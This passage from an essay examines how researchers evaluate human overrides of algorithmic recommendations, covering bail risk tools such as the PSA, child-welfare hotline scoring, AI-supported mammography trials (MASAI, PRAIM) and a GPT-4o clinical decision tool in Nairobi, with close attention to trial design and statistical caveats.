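The comparison with the PSA alone is clearer. Following every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail and, for new violent crime, a significantly higher total error. The total error result is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 5 percent of arrestees committed a new violent crime. A court that gave everyone a signature bond would therefore have been wrong in about 5 percent of cases. When an event is that rare and both kinds of error count equally, the harsher system will almost always appear less accurate.

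The researchers also had Llama 3, an open language model, decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. This is weak evidence about what a current model could do, because Llama 3 is much older than today's models and had no access to what the police and lawyers told the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when the county should show judges the PSA. They found that judges should see it only when both six-point scores are relatively high and the violence flag is on. For new crime, this rule would reduce the error rate by an estimated 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

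Imai, Jiang and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. The share of women given cash bail was 21 percent without the PSA and 16 percent with it. With only about 200 women in each arm, that gap could easily be chance.

The trial's final results have been available since January 2024. The Dane County Community Justice Council announced their presentation to the county in *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), and Griffin, Danser and colleagues summarised the final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Ben-Michael and colleagues used only the interim data, so their figures are not the trial's final results on the PSA.

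In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the county received the results. This ended the comparison because judges no longer decided a group of cases without the PSA.

### Counting what happens under both decisions

The method used in Dane County counts some cash bail decisions as correct even though the bail prevents nothing. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose counting what would happen under each decision, and they sort people into four types. *Safe* people would not reoffend under either decision, and *hopeless* people would reoffend under both. *Preventable* people would reoffend only if released without bail. *Backlash* people would reoffend only if the judge imposed bail, perhaps because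 they would lose a job while in jail.

A *triage score* estimates the probability that a person belongs to each type, based on what the court knows about them. The court combines these probabilities with the loss it assigns to each result and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. Imai and colleagues develop the method but do not build a triage score for any court.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a new offence and a loss of 0.2 to imposing cash bail. An ordinary risk score predicts only what happens after release, so a court that relies on it in effect assumes that a defendant given cash bail could not commit a new offence.

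| Type | Loss if released | Loss if given bail | Loss if given bail, ignoring later offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preventable | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hopeless | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Backlash | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose there are 100 young men and 100 older men, and 40 in each group would reoffend if released. A risk score gives every man the same 40 percent. All 40 cases among the young men are preventable, but among the older men only 10 are preventable and 30 are hopeless. Releasing either group results in a loss of 40. Imposing bail results in a loss of 20 for the young men and 50 for the older men, so the court should impose bail only on the young men. If the court relied on the risk score, it would impose bail on both groups.

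Nobody can observe a person's type, because that would require seeing what he does under both decisions. In this example the court needs only the reoffending rate under each decision, which is 40 percent with release and zero with bail for the young men, and 40 and 30 percent for the older men. These rates are enough because the losses are *additive*, meaning that each outcome adds its own loss whatever the other outcome would have been. Imai and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the expected loss only if it has this form. A court could not estimate its expected loss if it added a special penalty for backlash cases, beyond the losses from bail and the offence.

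The framework can also include *regret*, an extra loss when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. When the judge has only two options, regret changes how people interpret the losses, but losses without a regret term could produce the same ranking. With more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail, regret can produce rankings that those losses can't.

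### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues applied the framework to a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Each defendant was randomly assigned to have the PSA shown to the judge or withheld, and kept that assignment if arrested again. Judges made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, any criminal record the judge chose to look up and, in one arm, the PSA. The study excluded people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

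The PSA was harsher than the judges in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah. In Utah, 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the PSA ended in cash bail even though the PSA would have recommended release. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1 percent. In both arms, judges released someone against a harsher recommendation in only about 5 percent of cases. The finding that following the PSA alone would lead to more unnecessary bail therefore applies to Dane County's judges and formula, and may not hold elsewhere.

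Whether Utah's judges decided better with the PSA depends on the penalties assigned to their decisions. The more heavily the researchers penalized cash bail, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. Adding some regret for unnecessary bail widened that range further, but more regret had less effect, because in this set-up it also raised the penalty for releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble.

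The researchers also searched for the best simple rule, a decision tree with at most two levels. As the cost of bail and the regret rose, the tree's advantage over judges in both arms grew. Accounting for what happens after bail sometimes changed the best rule considerably. For missed court dates, with a small amount of regret, the new rule assigned bail much less often.

These results illustrate how conclusions depend on values, which the researchers chose themselves. One questionable choice, made in most of their settings, is to treat an offence after release as worse than the same offence after bail because it looks worse for the judge. This favours bail for people who would offend under either decision, although bail does nothing for their victims. A court that cares about the offence rather than the blame should treat the two as equally bad. It also has to give bail itself a penalty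 large enough to account for time in jail, because some people avoid a new arrest only by being locked up.

For a yes-or-no decision, researchers can compare judges with and without the PSA under the same assumptions as in Dane County. With the losses in the table above, they could ignore the four types and just count new offences and bail orders in each arm. But to evaluate the PSA alone or find the best rule, they need to estimate what would have happened under decisions the judges did not make.

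This requires a stronger assumption, called *unconfoundedness*. Among people with the same file and the same recommendation, those who received bail and those who went free must not differ in how they would behave under either decision. The trial does not guarantee this, because it randomised the PSA, not bail. If a judge imposes bail because a man looks agitated in court, and agitated men reoffend more often, bail will appear to cause offences that would have happened anyway.

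This assumption is unusually plausible in Utah, because no judge saw the defendant and the researchers obtained the files. They still had to use a language model and a second neural network to reduce each officer's account to a small set of numbers, which may leave out a detail that influenced the judge. The method also requires that, for each kind of file, some people receive each possible decision. If judges always impose bail after a certain kind of arrest, the researchers cannot observe what happens when people arrested in that way are released without it. In Dane County, judges heard from lawyers about jobs, families and the arrest itself, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues had only some of that information. They therefore tested how much their conclusions would change if something unrecorded had influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour.

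## Learning from past overrides when no trial is possible

Most organisations that use an algorithm have never run a randomised trial of it, but they usually keep records of the recommendations, the final decisions and some of the outcomes. These records can show whether overrides add information if something close to chance influenced the decisions. That might be a duty rota that assigns similar cases to strict and lenient judges, a cutoff in a risk score, the date a court introduced a tool, or a software fault.

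### Why overridden and accepted cases are not comparable

The obvious approach is to compare outcomes when reviewers override the algorithm with outcomes when they follow it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended jail in about 16 percent. Judges overrode 54 percent of the jail recommendations and 12 percent of the release recommendations. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released in line with it.

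That may show only that the score predicts risk, not that judges were wrong to override it. Suppose that 40 percent of all high-scoring defendants would misbehave if released, and that judges release the safer half, of whom 28 percent misbehave. The judges have chosen well, even if only 15 percent of low-scoring defendants misbehave. A researcher can't tell this without knowing the 40 percent figure, which the court can't observe because the other half are in jail.

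A plain comparison also does not separate a judge's judgement from her tolerance for risk. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about every defendant's risk, but is willing to accept more risk, will override often without adding any information. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 85 percent of defendants, they compare her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores.

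### Judges who take cases by rota

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used an earlier form of this comparison. When a rota assigns cases, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 and strict judges release 80, a researcher can take the lenient judges' 90 and remove the ten with the highest risk scores. The remaining 80 all went free, so the court knows how they behaved. If fewer of them misbehaved than of the 80 whom strict judges released, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut jail populations by 42 percent with no rise in crime, as Albright (2025) notes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. But they compared the algorithm with judges working alone, so they did not test overrides.

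Angelova and colleagues studied judges who could see the algorithm's advice. They also estimated how the algorithm would perform by itself, including with defendants whom even lenient judges detained. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score. Each of the 62 judges had released a different share of this group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, fitted a straight line to the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height there estimates the share who would misbehave if the court released the whole group. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, had earlier used judge assignment to estimate average risk by race.

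For defendants whom the algorithm would release, who made up 84.5 percent of cases, the estimate was 13.8 percent. For all defendants it was 14.7 percent. Repeating the procedure at other cutoffs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the judges' range. The effect of judge *j*'s overrides is then

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the algorithm's rate when it releases the same share. If a judge releases 84.5 percent of defendants and 16 percent of them misbehave, she does 2.2 points worse than the algorithm. She also does worse than a lottery, which would give 14.7 percent at any release rate.

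After allowing for luck, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. The standard error is 6 percentage points, so the share who did better could be between almost none and about a fifth. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than a lottery. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

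The result depends heavily on extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those misbehaved. If the rate for everyone is 14.7 percent, only about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, which would mean that the judges as a group detained safer people than they released. But if almost every judge detains a few obviously dangerous people, misconduct could rise steeply as the release rate approaches 100 percent, and a straight line would miss this. The 14.7 percent estimate also has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so the rate among detained defendants could be as high as about 20 percent. The claim that most judges do worse than chance is therefore much less secure than the claim that they do worse than the algorithm.

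Angelova and colleagues tested the line in several ways. Replacing it with a more flexible curve lowered the estimate for all defendants to 13.5 percent, which makes the judges look worse. They also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed whatever most favoured the judges about the remaining defendants. Even then, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the rota, best-case and worst-case assumptions would put that share anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

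The rota must also be fair. If clerks steered difficult defendants to strict judges, the lenient judges' results would look too good and the line would come out too low. The researchers compared the recorded characteristics of defendants who came before different judges on the same shift and found no sign of this. The check could still have missed steering based on something outside the records.

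### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often. Judging by the algorithm's inputs, they and the other judges released similar defendants at similar rates. The two groups did not differ significantly in experience, race, gender or political affiliation. The only significant difference was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

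Angelova and colleagues then built a model for each group that predicted its release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. After a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

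Differences between judges persisted from the first half of their cases to the second, with a correlation of 0.64, so they were not just luck. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to decide which judges to trust. The researchers counted a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the group includes some judges who probably did worse.

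The better judges may also have succeeded partly because of the conditions they set for release. They were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. If these conditions prevent misconduct, a judge can have good results without being any better at telling who is dangerous. The method can't separate the effect of conditions from that of better prediction, because it treats each person's behaviour after release as fixed.

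### A cutoff and a start date in Kentucky

People who score just above and just below a cutoff are often nearly alike, so researchers can compare them instead of relying on the rota. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky, where court officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). From June 2011, a law recommended bail without payment for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason. The scoring did not change, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it.

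Before the law took effect, judges waived payment for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This comparison assumes the two shares would otherwise have moved together. They did before June 2011, but this check is weak because Albright had less than three months of earlier data with the same scoring.

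She also compared defendants just below each cutoff with those just above it. The table gives the difference between the two groups in how often judges waived payment.

| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | +6.2 |
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | +2.0 |

Both before and after the law, the risk label changes at the upper cutoff, and so does the share of people with an earlier felony conviction. Subtracting the difference measured before the law removes both influences and leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. However, the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may have ignored before. The lower cutoff helps show how many did, because people on both sides of it get the same recommendation and only the label differs. The difference there before the law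 was 80 percent of the difference afterward, so judges had apparently used the label in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, Albright puts the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

Judges also waived payment about 15 percentage points more often for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame when a released defendant misbehaves. Avoiding blame is also the motive in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

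These results could be wrong if another of the law's roughly 110 sections affected moderate-risk defendants but not high-risk ones. One section directed police to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests, so Albright left those offences out.

She measures bail decisions, not what defendants did next, so she does not test whether overrides were right. Judges accepted recommendations in cases where the same risk information had not persuaded them before. Researchers studying past decisions therefore can't assume that a judge who followed a recommendation agreed with the algorithm's assessment of the case.

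### Using a cutoff to judge the overrides

If a court records how released people behave, it can use a cutoff to test whether judges have good reason to disagree with the algorithm. Suppose that judges release ten more people per 100 just below the cutoff than just above it, and that four more per 100 misbehave. Because of the recommendation, judges released ten people whom they would otherwise have jailed, and 40 percent of them misbehaved. If only 20 percent of the other released people with similar scores misbehaved, the judges had useful information about those ten that the score didn't include. If the two rates are equal, the judges knew nothing useful about the ten beyond their scores.

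This calculation assumes that the recommendation affects behaviour only through release, and that nobody adjusts scores to get a defendant below the cutoff. An unusually large number of cases just below the cutoff would suggest that someone does. The result also applies only to people near the cutoff, where the algorithm is often least sure. Judges could decide those cases well and still do harm by overriding the algorithm in clear cases.

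*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the risk scores that judges in Virginia receive when sentencing. In a talk on early results, Doleac (2019) reported that scoring just above the low-risk cutoff raised the chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points, so judges did respond to the scores. Yet Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety or drop in incarceration, because judges also systematically departed from the recommendations.

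A 2018 brief by the same two researchers for the American Constitution Society also reports little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky. This is compatible with Albright's result because she counted money bail, not jail, and waiving bail for someone who would have paid it does not reduce the number of people in jail.

A comparison based on the date a state adopted a tool can also fail if crime, policing or sentencing law changed at about the same time. Comparing places that adopted the tool on different dates can reveal this, as can looking at offenders the tool does not apply to. If those offenders' sentences changed just as much, the tool was probably not the cause.

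### When the displayed score was wrong

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have the caller's account, hundreds of items of administrative data and a risk score calculated from those data. Guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is among the highest. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova took advantage of a fault that had made some displayed scores wrong, and found that staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one.

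The fault resembled the errors that researchers deliberately plant in test cases, but it affected real families. To use such a fault, researchers recalculate what each score should have been and compare families who have the same correct score but different displayed scores. Suppose staff investigate 40 percent of families correctly shown as 10 and 70 percent of families correctly shown as 18. If they investigate 46 percent of families whose score should be 10 but appears as 18, the false score has moved the investigation rate a fifth of the way from 40 to 70 percent.

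Such a small shift would not prove that staff noticed the fault, because people who ignore every score would also resist the wrong ones. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) gives the staff more credit, explaining that the software had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare and that staff could look up the correct information themselves. Reviewers who see only the score could not have checked those inputs.

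The comparison assumes that the affected families did not differ from the others in ways that staff could see but the correct score left out. This is doubtful when a fault concerns one kind of data, since it will affect families with some histories more than others. Researchers can check how often staff investigated similar families before the county introduced the score. If staff already investigated them unusually rarely, the fault may not explain the result. Staff who resist a faulty score may also still misjudge what a child needs, since even a correct score does not guarantee a correct decision.

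Lee and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues (2022) that staff at this hotline narrowed the algorithm's gap between Black and white children. One objection is that the gap under the algorithm alone describes a rule the county never applied, since it used the score as advice, and a different cutoff might give a different gap. Researchers would need to know how children fared in the cases where staff did not follow the score to tell whether the narrower gap came from better decisions. Even then, an investigation changes both what happens to a child and what the county learns about the family.

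### Aims that the algorithm does not measure

Hotline staff may have narrowed the gap on purpose, because they cared about fairness as well as risk. A study that evaluates overrides against a single outcome will count such decisions as mistakes. This objection is especially strong in sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims. Youth may raise a defendant's risk score, for example, while a judge sees it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac describe the Virginia judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

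Bail is an easier case because the law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied lets judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. Judges might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, or favour some defendants. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct, and again with every offence weighted by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

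They also compared defendants only with others of similar race, age, education or charge. If judges were knowingly accepting more risk from young people, they should appear to make fewer mistakes when young people are compared only with each other. But in every subgroup, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the weaker judges were probably not giving up accuracy to reduce those disparities.

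Rambachan (2024) developed a more general way to separate aims from mistakes. The researcher lists the features a judge may care about for their own sake, such as age and charge, and assumes that the rest of the file matters only as evidence of risk. Among defendants of the same age and charge, a judge who reads risk correctly should release those below some level of risk and detain those above it. If she releases some with a 30 percent risk and detains others with a 10 percent risk, she has misjudged the risk, because no aim on the list can explain those decisions. The court doesn't know how detained people would have behaved, so the researcher has to estimate or bound their risk, for instance from the decisions of more lenient judges.

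The conclusion depends on which features are on the list. A judge might detain homeless people in winter because she thinks they are safer indoors. If housing is missing from the list, she appears to misjudge their risk, and adding it may remove the apparent mistake. If every feature were on the list, no decision would count as a mistake, so researchers have to defend what they leave out. Asking reviewers to give a reason for each override, as Kentucky did, provides some evidence. A judge who gives "flight risk" as her reason is making a claim about risk, and the court can check how often such claims are right among defendants who go free.

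## Running trials in medical services

A court usually learns within months whether police have rearrested a released defendant. A breast-screening programme may wait two years to find out which cancers its radiologists missed, because a woman whose mammogram looks normal goes home without further tests. A trial in a working clinic, unlike an experiment with written cases, can also harm patients if the new way of working is worse. Researchers must therefore decide in advance when they would stop the trial, what they will measure while they wait for the final outcome, and how large a loss they would accept in return for a saving.

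### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The second reading finds about 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether radiologists could safely skip the second reading when software rated an image as lower risk.

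In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, they first read the images without further help and then looked again with marks on the suspicious areas. The researchers told them to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without the software.

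In the MASAI trial, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew the group. The radiologists did know, since the two groups required different work. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Contamination between the groups was possible because the trial randomised examinations rather than radiologists.

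Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected that knowing the risk would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But a radiologist who trusts a low score may overlook a cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10, but only one for about every 5,000 that scored 7 or less. These figures don't measure how many cancers they missed in the low-scoring images.

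To limit the risk to patients, the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women had joined. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists in the AI group were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. Radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so the trial continued.

### Why cancers between screenings matter most

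*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the two-year follow-up.

| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
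| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per 1,000 women and did 44 percent fewer readings. But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily make anyone healthier. Some *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, would never cause harm, and women who learn of them may have treatment they don't need. Lång and colleagues cite two earlier warnings. After clinics introduced older detection software, they found more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones. Three-dimensional mammography also finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces the number of cancers that appear later.

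The number of cancers detected is a *stand-in measure*, which researchers can collect early but which matters only if it predicts the outcome they care about. The main outcome in the MASAI trial was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers usually have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and in 20 to 30 percent of cases the earlier mammogram looked highly suspicious. Radiologists cannot reduce the number of interval cancers by finding harmless ones at screening. This number is still a stand-in for deaths, but comparing deaths would take many more years and women.

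The table also shows how *sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening, can mislead. It was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. But the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 could be cancers that radiologists will find in the control group at the next screening, harmless cancers, or partly the result of chance. If all 65 were harmless and we left them out, sensitivity with AI would be about 77 percent, and roughly half the gain would disappear. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group. The next screening round should show how many of the 65 were cancers that radiologists had found early.

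### How to show that a cheaper method is good enough

A hospital that wants to save money without harming patients learns little from a small trial that finds no significant difference. In a *non-inferiority* trial, researchers set in advance the largest loss they would accept, called the *margin*. They call the new method non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

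The MASAI trial set its noninferiority margin at 20 percent more interval cancers. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Since 18 percent is below the margin, AI-supported screening passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces text from *The Lancet*, nevertheless reports a 12 percent reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

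The choice of margin is partly a value judgement. The margin allows 20 percent more interval cancers, which at the control group's rate is about 0.35 more per 1,000 women. With AI, radiologists did about 920 fewer readings per 1,000 women. At the margin's limit, the programme would therefore accept one extra interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved, or about 52 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Many patients would reject that trade-off. The result suggests that Sweden did not have to make it, but a hospital planning a similar trial should do this calculation before it copies the margin.

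Non-inferiority trials have two further weaknesses. Contamination can hide a benefit in an ordinary trial, but it makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Margins can compound over successive trials. A hospital that later tests an even cheaper method against AI-supported screening, again with a 20 percent margin, could end up with 44 percent more interval cancers than it started with.

MASAI's results may not hold everywhere. All the readings were done at one unit, with one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software. Another long-term concern is loss of skill, which researchers have studied in colonoscopy.

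### When radiologists choose which images to read with AI

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each examination, with or without AI. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged an image unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

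Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the images tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. As a result, the group of examinations read without AI contained more suspicious ones. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

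They used *overlap weighting*. For each pair of radiologists and each kind of tag, they estimated the chance that at least one reader would use the AI viewer. Suppose a pair reads 90 of 100 normal-tagged examinations with AI and 10 without. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 10 a weight of 0.9, so both sets count as 9 examinations. If the pair reads 30 of 100 other examinations with AI and 70 without, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and both sets count as 21. After weighting, the AI and control groups have the same mix of radiologists and tags.

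| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Weighting more than doubled the difference in detection, to 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), and reversed the difference in recalls. The conclusion that AI finds more cancers without recalling more women therefore depends on the adjustment. The main analysis adjusts only for the radiologists and for whether the software had tagged the image as normal. If radiologists switched viewers when an image looked difficult in a way the tag did not capture, the bias would remain. The researchers repeated the analysis with a dummy treatment, which should have had no effect, and estimated an effect of 0.8 percent (confidence interval −9.9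 to 11.6). That interval is wide enough that the check could easily miss a moderate bias.

The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists in the AI group found 204 cancers after accepting an alert, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second reader might have caught some. The real effect is therefore probably positive, though its size is less certain than in MASAI.

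PRAIM also had no data on interval cancers when it was published. About 60% of the extra cancers it found (one per 1,000 women) were in situ, a larger share than in MASAI, so there is more reason to ask whether some were harmless. The manufacturer, Vara, updated its software ten times during the study and employs some of the study's authors. A hospital that wants to learn from its own rollout could avoid the worst of these problems by assigning the viewer at random, even if only for a few months.

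### A language model in the consulting room

Mammography software scores a finished image, while a language model can comment during a consultation. However, it is harder to judge afterwards which decisions in a consultation were right. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red warning but may then ignore it.

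*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the officers at each clinic and ran it silently for the others. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows the reduction in errors compared with officers without the tool.

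| Errors in | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits in which the physicians found treatment errors fell from about 57 percent to about 49 percent.

In the first month, Penda trained officers to use the tool but did little to get them to act on its warnings. The final signal was red in 35 to 40 percent of their visits, about the same as for officers who could not see the signals. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached officers who ignored warnings. Managers also sent each officer their rate of unresolved red warnings and their rank among peers. The share of visits with a final red signal fell to 20 percent for officers with the tool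 and stayed at 40 percent for those who could not see the signals.

Korom and colleagues conclude that active rollout was essential. It probably helped, but the study can't show how much, because Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its warnings during the first month, and officers had more practice by March. Only officers with the tool received the coaching, so part of the later gain may come from extra attention to their work rather than the software. To separate the two, Penda could have coached a random half of the officers without the tool on the same common errors.

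OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of its employees are authors. It also selected the physicians who rated the notes. Blind rating gives some protection against bias, but both OpenAI and Penda, which designed the tool, had an interest in the result. Two OpenAI models also rated the visits, and their ratings showed treatment errors falling by 19.1 and 21.5 percent, more than the physicians' ratings showed. The larger drop may reflect a bias in these models toward the kind of notes that another OpenAI model encourages.

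A more basic problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write more down, so a visit can look better on paper even if the patient gets the same care. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference was not significant, and about 60 percent of patients did not answer the call.

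*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics that relies less on notes. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. These checks give researchers a right answer that doesn't depend on what the health worker wrote down. But every worker drafted a plan without assistance first, so any improvement could also come from taking a second look.

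### Good advice without healthier patients

A second trial of AI Consult, with patients' health as its main outcome, began at Penda four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

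Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients but only 9 percent of the control group's, so the raw difference partly reflects differences between clinics.

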